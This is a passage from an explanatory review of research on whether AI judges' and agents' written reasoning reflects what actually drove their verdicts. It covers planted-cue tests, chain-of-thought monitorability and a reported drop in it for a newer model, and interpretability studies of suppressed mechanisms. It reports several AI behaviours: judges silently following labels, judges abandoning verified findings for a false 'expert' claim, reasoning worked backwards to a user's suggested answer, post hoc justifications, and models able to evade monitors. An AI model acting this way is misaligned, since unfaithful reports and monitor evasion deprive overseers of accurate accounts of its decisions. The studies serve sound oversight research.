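| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
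| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly. With "true" labels, three of them chose summary 1 every time, although the texts had not changed. The placebo badges had nearly the same effect on those three and pushed Qwen towards summary 2.

Tapwal and colleagues measure a label's effect as the rise in the share of verdicts for the side it favours. From the counts, Gemma's share rises from 0.54 to 1.00, an effect of 0.46. They also report the fraction of all movement in verdicts that went in the label's direction. That fraction is 1 for every judge under "true" labels, so it doesn't show that the rise was 290 verdicts for Qwen and 450 for Mistral.

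The results for flipped labels are hard to interpret. The judges still chose summary 1 in 750 to 1,000 cases, although it now carried the older program's label. One passage of the paper describes this as strong anchoring to the misleading label, while another reports almost no anchoring. If the counts are right, most judges preferred summary 1 whichever label it had. In that case, the presence of labels may have mattered more than their meaning, which would also change how to interpret the "true" condition.

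#### What happened to the explanations

Tapwal and colleagues did not count how often an explanation mentioned the label. They looked instead at cases where the verdict stayed the same under flipped labels, and measured how far the explanation moved. Their measure converts both explanations into vectors and computes:

δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

Here θ is the angle between the vectors, so identical explanations score 0. The reported averages of 0.75 to 0.81 imply a cosine of about −0.5 to −0.6, so the vectors point in largely opposite directions. That is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so these scores are weak evidence of extensive rewriting.

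A second measure is whether an explanation's wording is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. About 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer to the favoured label's description, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most 10% for the other three judges. A judge can write such an explanation without mentioning the label's influence. For example, it might praise a summary's "natural flow" because the label suggested fluent writing.

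The direct prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the verdict. The same is true of Haiku's remark, which came after its call.

A different prompt, "Proof-Before-Preference", reverses this order. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supports each with a quotation, and may not change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. Under "true" labels, judges using this prompt called 825 to 925 of 1,000 pairs ties and split the rest almost evenly.

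Merely telling the judges to consider the same four criteria produced larger shifts towards the label than the direct prompt did, from 0.55 to 0.71. An explanation organised by criteria can therefore look more careful even when the label has more influence on the verdict.

A judge using Proof-Before-Preference looked robust, but one that called every pair a tie would have looked just as robust. The labels were also visible while the judge wrote its notes, so they could have affected which passages it quoted. Tapwal and colleagues studied only one task and reported no confidence intervals.

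### Counting the explanations that name the cue

To find out how often explanations admit a cue's influence, a researcher can follow four steps:

1. Run the judge on every case without the cue, and store its verdicts.
2. Run it again with the cue and no other change.
3. Keep the cases in which the verdict moved to the side that the cue favours.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases name the cue.

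Suppose the retailer tests its supervisor on 200 refund files, and the supervisor pays 120 and holds 80. The engineer then adds a cue to every file: "A senior analyst recommends a hold." The analyst does not exist. The supervisor now holds 50 of the 120 refunds it had paid, and its other verdicts stay the same.

| Verdict without the note → with the note | Explanation names the note | Explanation omits it | Total |
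|---|---|---|---|
| Pay → hold | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Pay → pay | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Hold → hold | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The admission rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The 12.5% obtained by dividing all 25 mentions by all 200 files includes cases where there may have been nothing to admit.

In the 70 files that the supervisor paid both times, the note did not change the verdict, so an explanation that omits it may be complete. In the 80 files that the supervisor held both times, the note recommended what the supervisor would have done anyway. The supervisor may have relied on the note, the file, or both, and the comparison can't show which. An explanation that leaves out the note in any of these 150 cases is therefore not evidence of unfaithfulness.

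Some of the 50 changes could also be due to chance. If the engineer reruns the 120 paid files without the note and 10 become holds, only about 40 of the changes are due to the note. If all the chance changes are among the silent cases, the admission rate rises to 10 out of 40, or 25%.

If the note changed the verdict but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation left out a cause. The reasons it gave may still have been causes too. For example, the note might have led the supervisor to check the delivery address, find a recent change and hold the refund for that reason. Removing the address change while keeping the note would test this.

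The count also depends on what qualifies as naming the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) plants cues such as "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C", false metadata, and a code fragment that appears to grade the answer. For the professor cue, the model that counts admissions checks for any reference to a professor, an academic authority or Stanford, so an explanation that mentions the professor but rejects the advice could count as an admission.

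### Judges that never mention the label

The planted-cue test predates its use on judges. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a cue in the prompt could steer a model's answer while the chain of thought justified that answer on other grounds. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. Their chains of thought also seldom mentioned a hint that had clearly influenced the answer.

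*The Silent Judge* (2025) applied the idea to judges and found that none of their explanations named the planted label. A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found exceptions. It tested six judges on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers added a sentence about each text, for instance that its author was educated or uneducated, then swapped the two sentences. The table shows selected results. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first text.

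| Label | Texts | Judge | Shift | Explanations naming the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| New or old | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions of the label across all explanations, including those for verdicts that did not change. This makes no difference where the rate is zero, because then no explanation for a changed verdict mentioned the label. For Qwen3-235B's judgements of stories by educated authors, at least 74 of the 100 verdicts changed, so at most about 18% of the explanations for changed verdicts mentioned the label, even if every mention was in one of them.

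The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Almost half of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, but the ethnicity label had hardly any effect on its choices. Because a judge model can mention a factor that barely affected its verdict, a reader who relied on these explanations would infer a racial bias that the verdicts do not show, and could overlook the much larger effect of education.

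These judges are old by 2026 standards, and their output format again put the choice before the reason. On average, they named the labels more often when judging factual answers (10%) than when judging stories (2%).

### A judge that checks the evidence and then defers

Newer judges can use tools to inspect the work they grade. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges received the full trace of an agent's work and could run code, query databases and open files. Each first judged every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this after adding a cue, a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

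The false sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one example, the task was to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived both with and without the false sentence, but with it, the judge deferred to the "expert" and marked the work as failed.

Three models compared the two runs behind each harmful reversal and sorted the reversals by cause. They put 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's in the same category as the database example, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it for the cue. These traces contain both the overruled finding and the verdict that replaced it, so a reader can find the override without planting anything. However, the classification is not fully independent, because Opus 4.7 was one of the three models and had the deciding vote when all three disagreed.

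Brown and colleagues conclude that the reversals come from deference, not missing evidence. They also report that the two Claude judges reversed more often in runs with more steps, though harder cases could explain both the extra steps and the reversals.

Telling the judge to distrust earlier verdicts cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the cue corrected from 30% to 12%. About a third of the helpful corrections had come from a check that the judge skipped without the cue. In those cases the cue changed the verdict by leading the judge to a good reason, so an explanation that cited the new evidence would be accurate even if it left out the cue.

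### When a task requires written reasoning

A judge model can compare two summaries without writing anything first, so its verdict need not depend much on its explanation. Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot complete the task without it, because the intermediate steps then have to appear in the text, where a reader can see them. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed far more answers in algebra than in school-level science, which is consistent with this argument.

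A chain of thought can also be useful for monitoring without being a full explanation. Its monitorability is how well it lets an overseer detect misbehaviour. A supervisor's reasoning could omit several influences on its verdict and still reveal that the supervisor planned to falsify a log.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this property had weakened in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models. It also reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI tested the model under both ordinary conditions and conditions that encouraged it to evade the monitor.

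OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and its other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control over its written reasoning can more easily leave out what a monitor looks for.

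OpenAI's evidence gives the defenders' reply limited support. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But not finding hidden reasoning is weak evidence that there is none, and a decline at most output lengths suggests that the problem extends beyond short answers.

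The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Astra uses a looped design, which repeats some internal computation before producing more text, so more of the work can happen without being written out. Forkast links this design to Astra's less legible reasoning. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. They worried mainly that other companies would copy it and take it further. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers had co-signed a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

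Outsiders have few figures for comparing models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover the subject systematically. The paper recommends that developers test each major model before and after post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, to show whether that stage made its reasoning less faithful.

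The reply suggests that the retailer should look at what the supervisor's task requires. The supervisor may not need written reasoning to choose between "pay" and "hold" after reading two messages. If it first has to query the order database and compare dates, the trace will at least contain those queries and their results, though Brown and colleagues' example shows that the verdict may still contradict them.

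### Training a model to name the cue

A developer can also try to train models to give explanations that mention what influenced their answers. Cheah and colleagues turned their definition of a faithful explanation into a reward. Let I be 1 if an inserted word or phrase changed the model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when M = I and 0 otherwise.

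The rule also covers the cases that the planted-cue test sets aside. A test that looks only at changed answers would give a perfect score to a model that mentioned every insertion. Cheah and colleagues penalise those extra mentions. For evaluation, they use the correlation between I and M across a whole dataset. With a, b, c and d for the numbers of cases in which the insertion was influential and mentioned, influential and omitted, harmless and mentioned, and harmless and omitted, it is:

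φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the 200 refund files, a = 10, b = 40, c = 15 and d = 135. This gives φ ≈ 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the supervisor's mentions carry little information about when the note mattered.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The insertions were either random words or phrases that suggest the user's preferred answer. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.691 on unfamiliar question sets.

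With ordinary training on labelled examples, the models learned to predict which insertions would change their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still struggled to mention those insertions when explaining an answer. Rewarding disclosure closed much of the gap between predicting an influence and disclosing it.

Training a model to disclose one kind of insertion did little to make it disclose the other. Llama showed some transfer from random words to user preferences but none in the opposite direction, and Qwen showed no transfer either way. A supervisor trained to disclose random words might therefore not disclose an analyst's note. Sun similarly argues that each method in this line of research optimises its own proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures.

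The reward also works only with a cue that software can add and remove, so it cannot correct a model's account of a process that has no such cue. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false description of how it did arithmetic.

### A reason written after the action

All these tests compare a reason with a decision and infer whether one reflects the other. In the simulation in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), the software itself establishes that some logged reasons came too late to affect the decision. Groups of agents, usually twelve, decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent runs on Llama 3.1 8B and writes its choice with a one-sentence reason. In some runs, the other agents can read these reasons.

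The software adjusts the probabilities that the model gave to the two options and uses them to draw the action at random, rather than carrying out the written choice. If the adjusted probability of dismissal is 60%, the software escalates 40% of the time, even when the written reason argues for dismissal. When the reason and the action conflict, the software discards the reason. If other agents are supposed to see a reason, it prompts the model to write a new one that fits the action.

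Magistrali and Shani audited 92,874 decisions from the runs with visible reasons:

| What the other agents could read | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| The original reason, consistent with the action | about 73% |
| A new reason, written after the action was drawn | 11.0% |
| No reason | 16.2% |

In 27.2% of the decisions, the random draw overruled the choice the model had argued for. Roughly one in eight of the reasons the other agents could read was a replacement, which Magistrali and Shani call a post hoc justification. A replacement may mention considerations that the model did give some weight, but it would not mention the draw, which decided the action.

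These rates come from an unusual way of choosing actions, so they do not measure how often deployed agents invent reasons. The same problem can arise wherever software repairs a log. Suppose the retailer's system rejects any reason that contradicts the payment status and asks the supervisor for another. Every entry would then look consistent, even where the supervisor's first reason had supported payment. The override record would need to keep the rejected text and mark its replacement, because readers cannot tell from the final wording that there was an earlier reason.

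## One internal mechanism suppressing another in a language model

An engineer can configure a log to record a supervisor's rejected reason, but when one mechanism inside a model suppresses another, there is no such text to record. Researchers have to find both mechanisms in the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024 and a predecessor of the Haiku that played poker.

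### A default that familiar names switch off

Language models are first trained to continue text, and at that stage a guess is often the best continuation. Without its chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. Later training discourages such guesses. When a user asks the chat version which sport Batkin plays, it responds with an apology for not finding a record of him.

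Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to groups of features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with a particular word or idea, and researchers label it by looking at the texts where it appears. One group, "can't answer", is active when the assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to almost any chat between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names make the group more active. Another group makes the model more likely to name a sport, but for Batkin the "can't answer" group has the stronger effect.

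Michael Jordan's name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The push towards naming a sport then prevails, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

The same arrangement can also lead to wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. His name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. Haiku recognised the name but had no answer to the question, and it then guessed. The guess was plausible because both the paper and Karpathy are known for deep learning. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped run the study, Haiku activated none of the "known answer" features and declined to answer.

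### Building an attribution graph

The evidence for these groups comes from attribution graphs, which map the steps from one prompt to one output word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build them.

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which draw on earlier positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. A single unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated ideas, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' output using features. The training penalised both inaccurate reproduction and the use of many features at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, and on average about 235 were active at each position in a text.

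Replacing the MLPs with this network produces an imperfect substitute for the original model. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best substitute chose the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases. The test cases excluded words that the original predicted with high confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction at every layer and position to make the substitute's numbers equal the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These changes guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's output, so the match is not evidence that both models reach the output in the same way.

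With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature s has activation aₛ, and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, the value of the arrow between them is:

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

Feature t becomes active only if the sum of its incoming arrows passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat features contribute +5 to a "can't answer" feature. A "known entity" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of −3, so it contributes −6. The total is −1, so with a threshold of zero, the "can't answer" feature stays inactive.

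Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the nodes and arrows that least affect the output, which typically cuts nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

The corrections stay in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a trace ends when it reaches one. In one test, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the origin of the refusal.

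### Testing the links in the original model

Because the graph describes the substitute, each arrow is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, researchers change the features inside Haiku itself and observe the output, as in these experiments by Lindsey and colleagues:

| Question about | Change to Haiku's features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
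| Josh Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |

The first four results support the account that a default is being suppressed. The last one doesn't fit, because the "unknown name" features should have brought the default back. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their natural levels to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and links they found are only part of the mechanism.

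Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly. They compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature affects another with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions were good for the next layer but much worse many layers later, because small errors compounded.

### Whether other models decline by default

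In 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its highest score for a word that starts an answer, z(c), with its highest score for a word that starts a reply such as "I don't know", z(a):

Δ = z(c) − z(a)

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was lower on average for unanswerable questions, so the models partly distinguished them from answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

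To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Software chose settings that raised Δ on answerable questions and lowered it on unanswerable ones. It then applied pressure to raise all the settings and, in a separate run, to lower them all. Parts whose settings resisted this pressure counted as relevant, and they made up 5.2% of all parts in the median model. Nguyen and colleagues report that the push towards answering builds up in earlier layers, and that the push towards abstaining comes later and is often too weak to reverse it.

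This looks like the opposite of Haiku, where declining is the default and a familiar name suppresses it, though the studies used different models and questions. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions are unanswerable because a supporting document is missing or no definite answer exists, so recognising a name would not help the model answer them.

The researchers' labels for the parts can also be misleading. They call a part "commitment-promoting" if it raises Δ more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A part that had no effect on answerable questions but pushed strongly towards "I don't know" on unanswerable ones would also get this label, even though it promotes abstention. When the researchers amplified the parts labelled abstention-promoting a thousandfold, the models gave nearly as many unsupported answers as before, which is surprising if the label is accurate.

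*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model that detects invented names but doesn't decline to answer questions about them. One direction in its activations perfectly separated invented names from real ones, but for the question "Capital of Norlandia?", a reading of layer 25 gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The same direction also lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. The signal that a name is invented therefore pushed this model's output towards making something up, whereas in Haiku the signal for an unfamiliar name supports declining.

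Misfires like the one about Karpathy may also be hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) identifies a class of invented answers whose activations vary with the subject of the question. After training on 1,000 of these paired with refusals, a model declined only 33% of new ones. A second class has more uniform activations. Training on that class taught a model to decline new examples of it, but the model still declined only 28% of the first class. The Karpathy answer probably belongs to the first class, since it drew on what Haiku had learned about him, but the paper did not test that case.

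### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper usually adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds the tens. Haiku described this method when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had reached 95.

The attribution graph shows two parallel paths. One adds approximate values, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives about 92. The other adds last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

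Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path changed and the rough-size path mostly did not. Haiku answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

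Haiku's explanation is therefore partly right, because the final 5 does come from the 6 and the 9. The graph contains no step that carries a 1, although an incomplete graph could omit a step the model uses. The stronger evidence against the explanation is that it leaves out a path that estimates the size of the sum, and the answer changes when researchers disturb that path.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many human explanations to imitate, while its method of adding developed as training adjusted its internal connections. Haiku's explanation is plausible because it describes how people add, but it isn't faithful to the method Haiku uses.

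The same method showed Haiku working backwards from an answer in its written reasoning. The researchers gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423, which it cannot calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph shows that it got this value by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku changed its steps to reach the new one. On a problem with the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, Haiku reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

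### A remembered fact against a statement in the prompt

In the Karpathy case, one group of features stops another from becoming active. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which two competing mechanisms both stay active until the end. Its prompts include "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can complete this with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt.

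Ortu and colleagues used 10,000 such prompts, each about a fact that the model completed correctly when the false statement was left out. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. It chose the word in the prompt 96% of the time. To find out how it made this choice, they converted what each part of the model adds to the residual stream into scores for "Apple" and "Google".

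Both scores rose from layer to layer, and "Google" began to score higher after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to its lead than the MLPs did. Several heads copied "Google" from the first sentence. Two others, in the last two layers, supplied about 70% of all the opposition to it. These two heads also read the word "Google", and mainly lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

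The researchers then strengthened the same two heads by multiplying their attention to the false word by five. The remembered fact now won in 50% of cases instead of 4%, although the change affected only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues had tried four multipliers and kept the best one. Even then, the word in the prompt won half the time, so these heads strongly affect the outcome but don't fully control it.

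Ortu and colleagues treat recalling the true fact as worth strengthening. But the prompt begins with "Redefine", so a model that answers "Google" is arguably following the user's instruction. Identifying the heads that determine the model's answer does not establish which answer it should give.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on both models. They also found that individual attention heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. An engineer looking for two decisive heads in a current model may therefore find the same function spread across many heads.

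### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the failures follow from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three years, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside the correct year, but it doesn't show how Haiku picked out 1945, because that step happens through attention. An engineer might have the same problem in the refund case. If the supervisor holds the refund because its attention heads give more weight to the fraud agent's message, the graph would show the effect of that message but not why the heads gave it more weight.

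A graph can also fail to show suppression, because by default it contains only active features. The graph for Jordan's prompt would normally omit the "can't answer" group, which was successfully suppressed. The researchers found its role by comparing Jordan's prompt with Batkin's, for which the group was active. To find a suppressed mechanism this way, a researcher needs a second prompt in which the mechanism is active, and choosing that prompt requires some idea of what to look for.

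The substitute can also compute its output through different steps from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small artificial network whose true steps are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the right behaviour but hid the real steps. The pressure to use few features can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared two kinds of transcoder on a question about Copenhagen. The kind that handles each layer separately produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer kind collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could mislead someone about the layer at which one mechanism suppressed another.

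Other researchers can now check such results on models whose internals are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images, though human experts still work out the final circuit from each graph.

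Two projects apply it to unfaithful reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected sentences of a chain of thought to compare the text with the computation behind it. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a one-billion-parameter model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They looked for the difference using transcoders made for the model as it was before this training. A model with a known hidden behavior is a useful test because researchers can check a graph against what they know the model does.

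### Whether the losing mechanism was overruled

The Karpathy case seems to pass the but-for test for an override, which is based on what would have happened if the winning component had been inactive. The "known answer" and "known entity" features pushed Haiku towards answering, and it answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, it declined.

In these studies, suppressing a feature usually means setting its activation to a negative value, so that it pushes in the opposite direction, rather than to zero, which would make it inactive. In the refund case, this would be like replacing the fraud agent's "hold" with "pay" instead of deleting it. The experiment therefore shows that the features can control the outcome, but not that Haiku would have declined if they had merely been inactive.

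The losing side also may not always have made a proposal. The refund agent had written "pay $900" before the supervisor stopped it, but in Jordan's case the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, so the familiar name did more to prevent an objection than to defeat one. The word "override" fits better when both sides are active, as with "Apple" and "Google", or with Batkin, where Haiku's push towards declining outweighed its push towards naming a sport.

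A feature inside a model prevails because of its activation and its weights, not because anyone gave it the authority to override another. A reviewer therefore can't ask whether it stayed within its authority, as they could with a supervisor whom the head of payments had authorized to hold refunds. The components also depend partly on the researchers, who decide by hand which features to group, so two researchers could agree on every activation and still disagree about which mechanism had overruled which.

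## Agents that give in to a majority: what they say and what they still represent

When the refund agent switches to "hold" after reading its peers' messages, the trace doesn't show whether they persuaded it or it is just repeating their answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026), by Ziang Ni and Peng Zou, looks for the difference in an agent's activations. It checks whether the agent still represents a fact that its abandoned answer depended on, rather than tracing the steps behind an answer in an attribution graph.

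### Questions with an unstated middle term

An agent can complete the sentence "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is" with "Madrid" by going from the church to Spain and then from Spain to its capital. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. If the agent later answers "Rome" while its activations still represent Spain, it cannot have copied "Spain" from the text.

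Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer itself, using multiple-choice questions. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report regardless of its own view, which guaranteed that its stated letter differed from its preferred one. The method ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so they switched to reading the middle term.

In the main experiment, the agent first completes the sentence alone. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome". Their answer is correct for a different question, so it has its own middle term, here Italy. A moderator asks the agent to complete the sentence again, and the researchers read the activations just before it starts its second answer. The peers have the same role as the actors in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, who unanimously gave a wrong answer in front of one real participant.

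The test covers only facts for which the model correctly completes the first step, the second step and the combined sentence. The four models met this condition for 3% to 9% of the facts.

Ni and Zou pre-registered the study. Before testing each model, they fixed the hypotheses, the prompt format, the kinds of question and the layers to read. They made these choices using a separate set of facts with different middle terms. This prevented them from picking the layers that gave the best test results, although they changed the selection rules between models.

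### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

At its last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix U. This gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to the residual stream hₗ at an earlier layer l:

logit lens = U · norm(hₗ)

This works only if the earlier layer stores a concept in the same way as the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add a correction for the difference:

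Jacobian lens = U · norm(Jₗhₗ), where Jₗ = E[∂z(t′)/∂hₗ(t)]

Here z(t′) is the final-layer vector at position t′, which is t or later. The matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, shows how much each number in z changes for a small change in each number in hₗ. E is the average over positions and 1,000 varied prompts. The result is a ranking of the words that an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the two lenses are the same.

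Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the score for "Spain" is the second number at the last layer. Layer l stores Spain in the first number, and the later layers swap the two. Without normalisation, the logit lens gives "Spain" a score of 0 when hₗ = (1, 0). The Jacobian lens first applies the swap, which turns the vector into (0, 1), so the score is 1.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether what the lens reads affects what a model says. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" ranked high in the lens readings just before it answered. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The lens is still an approximation. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and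 the basic version handles only concepts that fit in a single token.

To score an agent, Ni and Zou count how often the original middle term is among the 100 highest-ranked tokens in the registered layers, then subtract the same rate for a control:

score = hit₁₀₀(original term) − hit₁₀₀(control term)

The control is the middle term of an unrelated question. Qwen3.5-4B has eight registered layers, so if "Spain" is in the top 100 in six of them and the control is in none, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The published scores average this over all agents that gave in by stating the peers' answer, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of the agents secretly disagreed.

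### What remained after the agents gave in

| Model | Agents that gave in | Score, Jacobian lens | Score, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In three of the four models, agents clearly still represented the original middle term after giving in. The highest score, 0.85, comes from only 54 agents, and they gave in on questions whose middle terms were easier to read from the start. A fairer comparison uses the same questions with peers who agree with the agent. Giving in reduced the score to 89% of that baseline in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

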